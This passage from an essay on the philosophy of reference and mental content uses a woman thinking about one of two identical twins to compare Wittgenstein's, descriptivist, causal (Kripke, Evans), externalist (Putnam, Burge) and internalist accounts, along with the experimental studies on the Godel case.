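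This works when the speaker knows both candidates, as he does in nearly all of Wittgenstein's examples. The man can choose between the pain and the piano because he is aware of each. But Ruth has never heard of Simon, and her answer, "the man from the train", doesn't distinguish between the twins. On Wittgenstein's account, the situation has to distinguish between them.

*Zettel* also contains a remark similar to the one about God. Wittgenstein asks whether someone who could see inside you could have seen that you intended to say a certain thing. If you had written your intention on a slip of paper, another person could have read it there, and Wittgenstein can't imagine a surer way for that person to have found out. He gives a second reason to doubt that people learn whom a speaker means by discovering inner processes. Suppose a man points and calls "Come here!", the wrong person steps forward,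 and the man says he meant the other one. A bystander may guess wrongly what went on in the man's mind as he called but still understand whom he meant.

The surroundings include shared customs. Weber gives the example of Jill, who paints a portrait of Jack. Jack asked for it and sat for it, Jill corrected it to look more like him, and he paid her. Her brushstrokes count as portraying Jack only because people have a practice of making pictures that are supposed to be of someone, just as moving a piece of wood puts a king in check only within the game of chess.

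### Explanation or refusal

Weber acknowledges that Wittgenstein never states necessary and sufficient conditions for a picture or thought to be of someone, and that Wittgenstein doubted anyone could. Jill could have painted Jack from memory, without a commission, and thrown the picture away, and it would still have been a picture of Jack. In *Zettel*, Wittgenstein calls it a mistake to say that meaning someone consists in anything at all.

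A more serious complaint is that the surroundings already include thoughts and actions that are about someone. Jack asked for a picture *of himself*, and Jill was trying to capture *his* mood. The account may explain how one thought gets its target from other thoughts and actions, but not how any of them came to be about anyone.

Weber accepts this and doesn't regard it as a fault. He argues that anyone who reduces aboutness to causes must use language that is itself about something, and so risks undermining her own position. This is a weak argument, since a physiologist can explain breathing while she breathes. He also argues that Jill's actions look as lifeless as the paint if we describe them as nothing but causes and effects. They do, but this may only show that nobody has yet given a good causal account.

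Weber suggests, more helpfully, that describing Jill's intention is like describing a function. The needle on a fuel gauge represents the level of petrol because of the gauge's role in the car, and a brake that fails is still for stopping the car. When we say whom Jill meant to paint, we are similarly saying what her picture is supposed to show, and so what would count as a mistake in it. We can say this without finding a further event in her mind.

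Wittgenstein does explain particular cases. An art historian who uses letters and receipts to work out who sat for a portrait has explained something, even if she has no theory of depiction. But Wittgenstein declines to give a general account of what it is for a thought to be about something. Whether he is being wise or evasive depends on whether such an account is possible. The two rules are attempts to give one, at least for names and thoughts about particular people.

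### Whoever fits the description

In *Semantics, cross-cultural style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues divide the traditional description theory of names into two parts. First, every competent speaker associates a description with a name. Second, the name refers to the only person who fits that description, or to the person who fits it best. If nobody fits, or several people fit equally well, the name refers to nobody.

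A looser version associates a name with a cluster of descriptions. One source is Wittgenstein's discussion of "Moses" in the *Investigations*. A speaker might say that by "Moses" she means the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt and, if that proved false, fall back on the child whom Pharaoh's daughter found in the Nile.

The theory extends easily from names to thoughts, and at first it gives the right answer about Ruth. She believes that the man she is worried about had a cough and was in her compartment on Tuesday, and only Daniel fits that description. Like Searle's account of memory, the theory is also compatible with the remark about God, because God would find only the description in her mind.

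The British philosopher P. F. Strawson raised a difficulty in *Individuals* (1959). Suppose that a distant region of the universe exactly duplicates ours, including a woman just like Ruth, on a train just like hers, with a man who coughs just as Daniel does. If Ruth describes Daniel only in general terms, her description will fit both men equally well, however much detail she adds. By the rule, she would then be thinking of nobody, but it is hard to believe that a remote duplicate could stop her from thinking of Daniel.

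Strawson's solution was that people identify things by relating them to themselves and to the present. Ruth can think of Daniel as the man who travelled with *me* last Tuesday, and his duplicate never travelled with her. This deals with the difficulty, but "me" is not a general description, and Ruth's duplicate uses it in the same way to refer to herself. God would have to know which of the two women was thinking the description to know which man it picks out.

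In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, Kripke objects to the theory with an example that involves no distant duplicate. Many people know nothing about the logician Kurt Gödel except that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. The description that these people associate with "Gödel" would then fit Schmidt, so according to the theory they would have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke thinks it obvious that they would have been talking about Gödel and saying something false about him.

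Suppose Daniel told Ruth that he had once swum the English Channel, when it was actually his twin Simon who had. Years later she has forgotten the train, the cough and the face, and remembers him only as someone who swam the Channel. If she wonders how he is getting on, the description she remembers fits Simon, but it seems more natural to say that she is wondering about Daniel and has a false belief about him.

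Many defenders of descriptions accept Kripke's verdict and change the description. Ruth may be thinking of the man she got this belief from, and a student may mean by "Gödel" the man other people call by that name. These descriptions fit the right men, but they mention the causal history that the rival theory relies on. Some people also probably have no such description in mind. A four-year-old, for example, can talk about her grandfather without any view about where her beliefs came from.

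### Chains of names

Kripke suggested that a name reaches its users through a chain. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from one speaker to another. Someone far along the chain can use it to refer to that baby, even if everything she believes about him is false. She may not know from whom she heard the name. It is enough that the chain does in fact lead back to him. (Putnam gave a related account of words such as "gold", whose users can rely on experts.)

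Kripke added the condition that each person who receives the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Without this condition, someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark would be referring to the emperor whenever he called the aardvark by name.

An intention to keep the reference is already about something, so the chain doesn't explain reference from scratch. Kripke didn't claim it did, and said he was offering a better picture, not a complete theory. In this respect he is closer to Wittgenstein than the usual contrast between them suggests. Weber quotes a passage from *Philosophical Grammar* in which Wittgenstein says that a thought about Napoleon is connected with him partly through his name, and that the name might be connected with him through how he signed it and how people addressed him.

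### Asking people about Gödel

Kripke's argument relies on a judgement about whom people would be talking about in an imaginary case. Machery and colleagues tested whether others share that judgement by giving stories in English to 31 Western students at Rutgers University in the United States and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. One story was about Gödel and Schmidt. Another was about a Chinese astronomer, Tsu Ch'ung Chih, who in the story stole the discovery of the exact times of the solstices. The students had to say whether a person who used the famous name was talking about the real discoverer or the thief.

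Students scored one point each time they chose the thief, which is Kripke's answer. The Western students averaged 1.13 out of 2, so they gave Kripke's answer slightly more than half the time. The Chinese students averaged 0.63, which is slightly less than a third of the time. The gap was a little over half a standard deviation. The groups hardly differed (1.23 and 1.32) on two other stories, in which a legend no longer contained any true details about the man who inspired it.

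A later meta-analysis combined 13 studies with 4,691 participants. In close copies of the original Gödel stories, Westerners gave Kripke's answer 55 per cent of the time and East Asians 36 per cent. Where studies compared the two groups directly, Westerners were 1.36 times as likely to give it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.20 to 1.54). Across all the stories and wordings, the ratio was 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27), and the results varied so much that a new study could easily find no difference. In the few studies that made it clearer that the question was about the reader's own view of whom the character meant, both groups gave Kripke's answer more often and the gap between them was smaller.

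The difference between cultures therefore seems to be real but modest, and to depend on how the researchers ask the question. The 55 per cent figure is at least as interesting, because most philosophers of language treat Kripke's verdict as obvious, yet the Westerners in these studies were almost evenly divided.

Some philosophers, including Michael Devitt and Timothy Williamson, reply that trained judgements count for more than students' judgements. Slezak, in *Philosophers, Autistics & Three Year-Olds*, answers that training is also an effective way to spread mistakes. He adds that even universal agreement wouldn't prove much, since everyone may share an illusion, as when two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends.

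The comparison with the lines is imperfect. Anyone can measure the lines with a ruler, but no way of checking what a name refers to is wholly independent of how people use it. If a community always treated "Gödel" as a name for whoever had proved the theorem, that is what the name would mean there. Surveys can provide only indirect evidence of such a practice, because how people judge a brief story may differ from how they use names.

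Slezak also suspects that stories like these mislead readers by letting them share an all-knowing narrator's knowledge. The same suspicion could apply to Ruth's case, since readers know about the twins and she doesn't. But if someone told her about them, she would presumably conclude for herself that she had been worried about the one on the train.

Under either answer to the Gödel question, God could not look into the speaker's mind and see whom he is talking about, because that depends on facts about other people. It depends on who did the proof if he is talking about the discoverer, and on how the name reached him if he is talking about the thief.

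### Madagascar

The British philosopher Gareth Evans showed in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973) that a chain can lead back to the wrong thing. An earlier form of "Madagascar" was a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island. He presumably intended to use it as his informants did, so both the chain and the intention lead back to the mainland. But anyone who now says that lemurs live in Madagascar is talking about the island.

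Kripke granted that his account needed a qualification, and suggested that speakers' present intention to refer to an island overrides the distant link to the mainland. Evans proposed a different causal account, in which a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. Nearly everything people now believe about "Madagascar" comes from the island.

Evans's account allows for mistakes as well as changes of reference. Suppose that an impostor took Napoleon's place shortly before Waterloo. Most of what historians believe about "Napoleon" would still come from the real Napoleon, so they would be writing about him and would be wrong that he fought the battle. But if the impostor had taken over when Napoleon was still an obscure officer, most of their information would come from the impostor, and they would be writing about him instead. Evans didn't give an exact method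 for weighing information, and there may not be one.

### Copying one man to picture another

Ruth doesn't need a name to think of Daniel, because she has met him. A causal theory could therefore say that her mental image is of whoever caused it. Weber reports Wittgenstein's objection that someone can copy one object in order to depict another. If a painter asks the local baker to sit for a picture of Saint Peter, the result is a picture of the saint.

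Ruth could do much the same in her head. Suppose Daniel had mentioned that he had an identical twin. She could then imagine the twin, Simon, by using Daniel's face as she remembered it. Every detail of the image would come from Daniel, but she would be imagining his brother.

A defender of causal theories can reply that there is also a causal chain from Simon to Ruth, through Daniel's remark about him. This is a good reply, since without the remark or some other information about him she could hardly have been imagining Simon in particular. But the defender then has to give up the simple rule that an image is of whatever it was copied from, and say which causal connections count without just choosing the one that leads to the man Ruth means. Weber adds that people can also draw someone fictitious, who cannot have caused the drawing. Causal theories need a separate account of these cases,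 and their defenders usually offer one.

### Knowing which man it is

Kripke's chains require very little of the thinker. In one of his examples, a person knows only that Richard Feynman is a physicist or something of the kind, but can still use the name to refer to him. Evans thought that having a thought about someone takes more. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he defended Bertrand Russell's principle that a person cannot make a judgement about an object without knowing which object it is. Evans took this to mean that she must be able to distinguish it from all other things. She could do so if she is looking at it, can recognise it, or knows something true of it alone.

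Evans imagined a man who once saw two identical steel balls circling on strings from the same point. The man now believes nothing about one ball that he doesn't also believe about the other. Evans found it plausible that the man cannot think about just one of them. If he says "I wonder where *that* ball is now", he hasn't singled out either ball.

Ruth satisfies Evans's principle on Thursday because she knows the man was in her compartment. The case is harder once she has forgotten the train and is left with only a face and a vague concern. A causal theorist can say she is still thinking of Daniel, since the memory came from him. Evans's principle seems to imply that she is thinking of nobody in particular. But people say "I keep thinking of a man and I can't remember who he is", and it makes sense for a friend to help them find out. Wittgenstein also allows that a face may come to mind so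 clearly that someone could draw it without knowing whose it is.

Ruth could still describe him as the man whose face she remembers. If that is enough to distinguish him, almost anyone who remembers a person can pass Evans's test. If it isn't, Evans has to say that she only seems to be thinking of someone.

In either case, the test doesn't determine which twin Ruth has in mind. It concerns an ability, which God might see by looking into her, but her exact double, who travelled with Simon, has the same ability to answer questions about the man in her compartment. At most, the test shows when a person is in a position to think of someone.

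### One face, two men

A final variation shows how the three answers differ. Suppose Ruth shared a compartment with Daniel on Tuesday and with Simon on Wednesday. Both men were coughing and wore grey coats, and she took them for the same man. On Thursday she thinks, "I hope he's seen a doctor."

Under the description theory, whom she is thinking of depends on which of her beliefs count. "The man with the cough" fits both brothers, and "the man I met twice" fits neither, so a strict version implies that she is thinking of nobody. Evans's idea of a main source implies that she is thinking of Daniel if she talked with him for two hours on Tuesday and only nodded to Simon on Wednesday, but it doesn't settle the question if the two meetings contributed equally.

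Wittgenstein would have us look at how the thought arose and where it led. Perhaps she was reminded of something Daniel had said about his chest, and went on to tell her sister about it. It would then be natural to say that she was thinking of Daniel, even if she had spent longer with Simon. If nothing like this happened, asking her wouldn't help. She would say "the man from the train" without hesitation, and on learning that there were two men, she might say she had meant whichever one was ill. That would be sensible, but it looks more like a decision than a report of what she had meant.

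In that case there may be no fact about which brother she was thinking of for God to find by looking at both trains. But this problem arises because she mistook two men for one. It gives no reason to doubt that she was thinking of Daniel in the original case, when only he was on the train.

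## Thinkers who are alike inside but think about different things

Ruth and her exact double, whose companion on Tuesday was Simon, are thinking of different men. Someone could accept this and still deny that it shows much about their minds. When two women each think "I'm hungry", their thoughts are about different people, but it is natural to say that they are thinking the same thing. Perhaps Ruth's thought and her double's also have the same content and differ only in whom they are about.

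In the 1970s the American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge used examples to argue that people who are alike inside can also differ in what their general words, such as "water", apply to, and even in what they believe.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, argued that two traditional assumptions cannot both be true. One is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its *extension*, the set of things the word is true of. The extension of "rabbit", for example, is the set of all rabbits. If both assumptions hold, two people in the same psychological state must use a word with the same extension.

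Putnam's counterexample is a story he retold in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Twin Earth is a distant planet almost exactly like ours, where people even speak English. But the liquid in its rivers and lakes has a long, complicated formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, instead of H2O. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, before anyone on either planet knows what the liquids are made of, a man named Oscar lives on Earth and his duplicate lives on Twin Earth. They have the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue.

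In a lecture handout, deRosset (2022) lists the claims that Putnam needs:

1. Oscar's word "water" is true of H2O and not of XYZ.
2. His double's word "water" is true of XYZ and not of H2O.
3. Oscar and his double are in the same psychological state.
4. So a speaker's psychological state does not determine the extension of his words.

The first premise needs defending, because in 1750 Oscar would have called a glass of XYZ "water". Putnam answers that Oscar would have been mistaken. Someone who points to a glass and says "This is water" implies that anything else is water only if it is the same liquid, and finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take years of research. So if chemists in 1800 had refused to call XYZ "water", they would have been correcting an old error, not changing the word's meaning. Putnam concludes that "water" is partly *indexical*, like "I" and "here",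 whose reference depends on who uses them and where. Roughly, "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the water around here.

The third premise is flawed because Oscar and his double cannot be the same in every cell. Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar's body is full of H2O and his double's is full of XYZ. This chemical difference plausibly has nothing to do with psychology, but an argument about the whole inner state shouldn't have to rely on that assumption. The simplest fix is to use a word for something that isn't in the thinker's body.

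### Elms and beeches

Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. Still, when he said "elm" he was talking about elms. He then imagined a Twin Earth where the two words are switched, and a double there who is the same as him molecule for molecule, which is possible because neither man has any elm or beech inside him. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head," because the double is talking about beeches when he says "elm," even though the two men are the same inside.

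Searle objected that Putnam's concepts of elm and beech cannot be the same, since Putnam knows that elms are not beeches. But the double also knows that what he calls "elms" are not what he calls "beeches", and neither man's knowledge determines which trees his words refer to.

The difference comes from other people. English speakers who can't recognise an elm rely on those who can, an arrangement Putnam called the *division of linguistic labour*. Many people wear or sell gold rings, but only a few need to be able to test whether a ring is really gold. The others can still use the word "gold" because they defer to those few. Putnam thought philosophers had treated words too much like hammers, which one person can use alone, when many words are more like steamships, which need a crew.

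### What people say about XYZ

According to *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), the standard judgement among philosophers of language is that XYZ is not water. Other people don't clearly share this judgement. In four studies reported in *Water is and is not H2O* (2020), Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that people tended to say the liquid on Twin Earth was water in one sense but not in another. They concluded that people use two standards for what counts as water, one based on its superficial features and the other on its deeper causal properties.

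Phillips and Plunkett (2023), in *Dual Character Concepts*, describe this as a claim that some words for natural kinds have a "dual-character structure". The usual examples are words such as "scientist". A man who holds a post in physics but doesn't care about the truth is a scientist in one sense, but people may also say he isn't really a scientist.

Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä obtained similar results in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2021). In three experiments, both appearance and underlying structure affected whether people applied a word to a new sample. Their judgements also came in degrees, depending on how similar the sample was to familiar ones. This fits badly with the idea that a word is either true or not true of each thing, although Putnam had called that idea a severe idealisation.

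These results make Putnam's first premise less obvious than many philosophers assumed, but they don't refute the argument. If there is even one sense in which XYZ is not water, then in that sense Oscar's words and his double's are true of different things. The elm case is also less open to this objection than the water case, since hardly anyone would say that a beech is, in a sense, an elm. Presumably few people would say that Simon is, in a sense, Daniel either.

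### A mistake about arthritis

Twin Earth shows at most that people who are alike inside can differ in what their words are true of. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) argued that they can also differ in what they believe.

In his example, a man has had arthritis for years. He has many true beliefs about it, for instance that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he accepts this and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

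Burge then supposes that the man lived in a different community, where doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. Everything that happens to his body is the same from birth until he speaks to the doctor. He has the same pains, hears the same words and is inclined to say the same things. There, he would be right to say "I have arthritis in my thigh". Burge argues that he would have no beliefs about arthritis, because no word he knows would mean arthritis. He would believe something else, although nothing inside him would be different.

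This example doesn't involve a strange liquid. The man's past experience is also the same in both cases, so an internalist cannot reply that the two men learned the word from different things.

The most natural objection is that a community may decide what a person's word means without deciding what he thinks. Suppose a woman believes "biennial" means twice a year. Someone tells her that a festival is biennial, and she expects the next one in six months. It would be misleading to say she believes the festival takes place every two years, even though she would correct herself at once if someone showed her a dictionary. Some philosophers similarly hold that Burge's patient had his own notion, which covered ailments in the thigh, and that what he believed was true.

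Burge's account of the patient is more convincing than this. If the man had only used the wrong word, he should have told the doctor that he still had the thing he was afraid of, whatever its proper name. Instead, he takes the doctor's answer as news about his disease. The festival example does show, however, that people don't always think what their words mean in their community, and it is hard to say how bad a misunderstanding has to be before this happens. The elm case gives externalists firmer support, because someone who can't tell the trees apart need not have misunderstood anything.

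### What externalism says

Philosophers usually state the disagreement in terms of *supervenience*. According to *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, states of one type supervene on states of another type if the first cannot differ without a difference in the second. For example, the total on a shopping bill supervenes on the items and their prices, because two bills with the same items at the same prices must have the same total. Two different bills may also have the same total.

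Internalism, in its strongest form, is the claim that content supervenes on the whole inner state. Externalism is the denial of this. If I(x) is a thinker's whole inner state and C(x) is the content of her thoughts, the two views are:

- Internalism: for all possible thinkers x and y, if I(x) = I(y), then C(x) = C(y).
- Externalism: there are possible thinkers x and y for whom I(x) = I(y) but C(x) ≠ C(y).

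This is the "fixing" relation from the argument about Ruth, so a single pair of thinkers is again enough to refute internalism. Externalism can therefore be true even if what is inside a person matters a great deal and many of her thoughts, perhaps including those about numbers, depend on nothing else.

Externalism also allows that thoughts are in the head, although Putnam's slogan about meanings seems to suggest otherwise. According to a review of *Foundations of Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the slogan is misleading on Burge's view. Oscar and his double do have different thoughts in their heads, but what makes the thoughts different lies partly outside. Donald Davidson compared this to sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it. An identical burn from a lamp would not be sunburn. For the definition to work, we therefore have to describe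 the whole inner state without mentioning what anything in it is about. Otherwise Oscar and his double would differ inside just because their thoughts are about different liquids.

The philosopher Sarah Sawyer exaggerated when she told the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now". When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009, about 51 per cent accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, 20 per cent favoured internalism, and the rest gave other answers.

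### Whether a brain in a vat could think that it is one

In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam used externalism to argue against an old kind of scepticism. He imagined that all thinking beings are, and always have been, brains in a vat of nutrients. The universe just happens to contain the vat and an automatic computer, which gives the brains experiences exactly like ours.

The argument relies on Putnam's causal constraint on reference. The brains' word "tree" doesn't refer to trees because it has no suitable causal connection with them, and the same is true of "vat" and vats. The vat keeps the brains alive, but it is no more closely connected with their word "vat" than with any other word. That word may refer instead to some feature of the computer's program, if it refers to anything. So a brain in a vat cannot think that it is a brain in a vat. Since we can think that we are brains in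 a vat, Putnam concludes that we are not.

Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, gives a clearer version, which each thinker has to go through for herself. In a slightly shortened form it runs:

1. In my language, "brain in a vat" means something.
2. Any meaningful expression in my language refers to what I would use it to talk about, so "brain in a vat" refers to brains in a vat.
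3. In the language of brains in a vat, if they have one, "brain in a vat" does not refer to brains in a vat.
4. So my language is not theirs.
5. If I were a brain in a vat, my language would be theirs.
6. So I am not a brain in a vat.

The American philosopher Anthony Brueckner objected that if externalism is true, a thinker who doesn't know whether she is in a vat doesn't know which language she speaks. She can be sure that the sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true in her language without knowing what it means. Wright answers that people can use a word to state what it refers to even if they can't identify that thing. Someone can know that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" refers to the Scarlet Pimpernel and have no idea who he is. This is a fair defence of the second step, though it leaves open how well externalism fits with people's knowledge of their own thoughts.

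Wright accepts the proof but thinks it does little to answer the sceptic. If a scientist had put Ruth's brain in a vat last night, her words would still refer to trains and doctors, because she learned them among real ones. Putnam's argument would not rule this out. The argument also works only against possibilities we can describe. The brains lack the concepts to understand their situation, and Wright points out that we might be in an equally bad situation that we can't describe either.

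Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, objects instead that Putnam's examples don't support his causal condition. Suppose someone thinks that the bald man in the corner is a spy, but there is nobody in the corner. There is no man he is thinking of, but his thought has the same content it would have had if a bald man had been there. Similarly, Ludwig says, one could hold that a brain in a vat thinks there is a tree in front of it, means exactly what we would mean, and is wrong. Putnam's examples may show that such a brain cannot refer to any actual tree, but this doesn't show that it cannot think about trees in general.

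Ludwig is right that these are different conclusions. But the thinker in his example already has the concepts of baldness and of a corner, presumably acquired from bald people and corners. We still need to explain how the brain's word "tree" means *tree*, since a concept built from shapes and colours alone would fit a tree-shaped fungus just as well.

### Whether both thinkers mean the same thing

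Some internalists deny that Oscar and his double mean different things. In *Thoughts on Twin Earth* (2016), Jacquette argues that if both men simply intend the liquid with the familiar look and taste, they are thinking of the same thing. Neither is thinking about chemistry. It would be a fallacy to infer that Oscar intends H2O because he intends water and water is H2O. In the same way, a woman who wants to meet the prime minister need not want to meet the worst singer in Parliament, even if they are the same person.

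Jacquette is right that Oscar doesn't think of the liquid *as* H2O, but Putnam's premise is about what the word is true of, and a word can be true of H2O without the speaker knowing it. Jacquette's proposal also works much less well for people than for liquids. A thirsty man may be happy with anything that looks, tastes and behaves like water. But good news about one brother doesn't answer both Ruth's worry and her double's, though it would if both women were worried about whoever has that face and that cough.

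Searle agreed that Oscar and his double refer to different liquids, but he thought that what is in their heads could explain this, and he concluded that meanings are in the head. On his account, "water" means something like "whatever has the same structure as the stuff that causes these experiences", or more loosely "the stuff around here". Each man is thinking of his own experiences and surroundings, so the description fits H2O for Oscar and XYZ for his double.

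This is closer to Putnam's view than it sounds, since Putnam also says that "water" refers to the liquid around here. They disagree partly about what to call a meaning. Putnam considered saying that the word has one meaning on both planets but a different extension on each, as people normally say about "I". He rejected this because he thought it would leave no reason to deny that one person's "elm" means the same as another's "beech". This reason is not decisive, because someone could treat "water" as indexical and explain "elm" by deference to experts.

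The choice makes no difference for Ruth, because God would still have to look at the train to find out who fits "the man who was in my compartment".

### Narrow content

A third group of internalists accept that Oscar and his double differ in one kind of content but hold that they share another kind, called *narrow content*. The term "narrow" comes from Putnam, who applied it to psychological states that don't require anyone or anything else to exist. Jealousy, as people ordinarily understand it, is not narrow, because a man can be jealous of his rival only if the rival exists. Putnam doubted that a psychology limited to narrow states would achieve much.

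Fodor took the opposite view in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Psychologists want to explain what people do, and Oscar and his double do the same things. When they are thirsty, each goes to the well and drinks. Fodor therefore thought that psychology needed a kind of content they share. He proposed that narrow content is a function, in the mathematical sense of a rule that gives one output for each input. The input is a thinker's surroundings and the output is the ordinary content that her thought would have there. If *n* is the narrow content of Oscar's thought that water is wet, then:

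- *n*(Earth) = that H2O is wet
- *n*(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

Ruth and her double also share a function of this kind. It gives a thought about whichever man was in the compartment, Daniel or Simon. Fodor admitted that nobody can state a narrow content directly, because any sentence used to state it would already have ordinary content. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) he decided that psychology could do without narrow content, partly because cases like Twin Earth hardly ever arise.

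Chalmers gave a more developed account in "The Components of Content" (2002). It relies on a difference between two ways of considering a possibility, which Ruth's case illustrates. If someone told her about the twins, she could accept both of these sentences:

- If it *was* Simon on the train, then I'm worried about Simon.
- If it *had been* Simon on the train, the man I'm actually worried about would have been somewhere else.

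Ruth can think about Simon's presence in two ways. She can treat it as something that may turn out to be true, or she can take it for granted that the man was Daniel and ask how things might have gone differently. Chalmers holds that a thought has a kind of content for each way of thinking. Its *primary intension* specifies whom the thought picks out for every way the thinker's own situation might turn out to be. Its *secondary intension* specifies whom it picks out in situations that might have arisen, given how things actually are. Ruth and her double have the same primary intension, which is their narrow content. Their secondary intensions differ, because Ruth's always picks out Daniel and her double's always picks out Simon.

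This is the best internalist reply because it explains both why people feel that the two women are thinking the same thing and why they feel that they aren't. Internalists who give it also concede that God could see Ruth's primary intension in her mind, if it is there, and still not know whom she was thinking of.

Critics doubt that narrow content is about anything, and they have a good case against Fodor's version. A function that gives Daniel in one setting and Simon in another is not about either man, just as a form with a blank space for the name isn't addressed to anybody. Chalmers can give a better answer. Ruth's primary intension can be right or wrong about her situation, and it would be wrong if she had dreamed the journey. So it does represent that there was a man with a cough in her compartment. It is about a man in the way that a child's wish for a dog, when any dog will do, is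 about a dog.

This account has more trouble with elms and beeches. Someone who can't tell the trees apart seems to have the same primary intension for both, unless it includes something like "the tree that people around me call 'elm'". In that case, an Englishwoman and a Frenchwoman who know equally little about elms have different narrow contents, because one relies on the word "elm" and the other on "orme". That is a strange result, though not an absurd one, for a kind of content that is supposed to capture how things are from the thinker's point of view.

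Chalmers also needs a way to describe the possible situations. The description has to use concepts that work the same way wherever the thinker is. Words such as "river", "train" and "doctor" do not meet this requirement, because someone could invent a Twin Earth story for each word, and two people who were alike inside would then mean different things by it. The most promising candidates are concepts of how things look and feel, and very general ones such as cause and position in space. Narrow content of this sort therefore depends on whether experience can represent anything independently of the thinker's surroundings.

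## Whether the thinker's own experience settles what she means

When Ruth worries about the man on the train, it seems to her that she is thinking about *him*, not just that she has in mind a face and a few words that could be about anyone. Some philosophers take this as a sign that experience is about things by itself, whatever the thinker's surroundings. Ruth also knows at once whom she means, without going back to the station to ask who was in the compartment. This raises a separate objection, because if her thought depended on who was on the train, it might seem that she would have to check.

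### Experience that seems to point at things

Until fairly recently, most philosophers of mind thought that feeling and aboutness had little to do with each other. On this view, an itch is a feeling that isn't about anything, and having a belief about something doesn't feel like anything. Horgan and Tienson (2002) call this *separatism* and reject it. They point out that when someone sees a red pen on a table, the red looks like the colour of an object over there, in a room with walls and a floor. They think nobody could have this experience without it seeming to her that something red was in front of her.

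Philosophers use the term *phenomenal intentionality* for aboutness that a state has simply because of what it is like to be in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised May 2026), most defenders hold that all other aboutness comes at least partly from this kind.

In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, Loar imagines looking at a series of lemons that he can't tell apart and thinking "that's yellow" about each one. Afterwards, someone tells him that he hallucinated some of them. He still finds it natural to say that all his thoughts presented their objects in the same way. He says the thoughts share the feature that each *purports to refer*, meaning that it points as if to an object, whether or not one is there. They can't share the feature of being about a real lemon, because in some cases there was no lemon.

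An externalist can object that even a hallucinated lemon must look some way, such as yellow, and that a person can represent yellow only if she has had some contact with yellow things. Loar agrees that what a general concept refers to depends on such contact. But he thinks these concepts can also purport to refer, so an isolated brain exactly like his could represent things to itself the same way he does.

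### The duplicate argument

Horgan and Tienson ask the reader to imagine a *phenomenal duplicate*, a creature whose experience is exactly like the reader's own throughout its existence. The creature may differ from the reader in every other way. It could be a brain in a vat, or a mind without a body. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If you seem to see a picture hanging crooked, so does your duplicate. In both cases the experience is accurate only if there is a picture there and it is crooked. So your perceptual experiences share much of their content.
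2. Your duplicate accepts what it seems to see, and accepting it feels the same as it does for you. So it has the same beliefs about what is in front of it.
3. It also wonders whether to cook meatloaf for dinner and hopes that its spouse isn't angry. These thoughts feel like yours and are connected with the same experiences. So it shares many of your other beliefs and hopes.
4. You and your duplicate need have nothing in common except experience, so experience alone must determine the content that you share.

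Horgan and Tienson add that although outside things cause experience, it otherwise depends only on the brain. If they are right, this shared content is narrow, and Putnam was wrong to think that a brain in a vat couldn't wonder whether there was a tree in front of it.

Many people will agree that the brain in the vat has a mental life that matches theirs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson objects in *Intentionality and Phenomenology* (2003) that judgements about such brains already reflect a theory, so opponents of that theory are likely to reject them. The same objection could be made to Putnam's opposite judgement.

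The first step is more convincing for shapes and positions than for pictures. A board with accidental stains on it can look exactly like a picture without being one, as in Putnam's example of spilled paint. So for experience alone to represent a *picture*, it would have to determine what makes something a picture as well as how pictures look. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) similarly objects that Horgan and Tienson don't make clear enough what kind of content they think experience determines.

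Even if experience and content always go together, this doesn't show which explains the other. In *The Significance of Consciousness* (1998), Charles Siewert argued that if it looks to someone as if there is an X-shaped thing in front of her, her experience is accurate or inaccurate without anyone interpreting it. Brie Gertler replied that perhaps representing an X-shaped thing gives the experience its feel. In that case, the feel would be a reliable sign of the content but wouldn't produce it.

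### Whether thoughts have a feel of their own

The duplicate argument needs more than sights and sounds, because the face and words in Ruth's mind fit more than one man. Horgan and Tienson therefore claim that conscious thoughts have a feel too, which changes whenever their content changes. One of their examples is the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about relatives who visit or about going to see them. They say that the sentence may sound the same both times, but that hearing it with one meaning feels different from hearing it with the other.

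Critics agree that there is a difference but attribute it to the images, emotions and inner speech that come with each reading. A reader may picture an aunt on the sofa for one reading and a long drive for the other. Wilson tried an experiment on himself. When he had the thought that George Bush was president, images and sounds from one of Bush's speeches came to mind. He then doodled, walked around the room and had the same thought again, but noticed nothing distinctive.

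The philosopher Angela Mendelovici has suggested a case in which images are less likely to explain a difference in how two thoughts feel. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon has a million, but both look like circles. Suppose that one person uses "megagon" correctly and another mistakenly uses it for chiliagons. Each looks at the kind of figure she uses the word for and thinks, "That is a megagon." They have the same word in mind and see almost the same thing, so any further difference in feel would plausibly belong to the thoughts themselves, but it is far from obvious that there is one.

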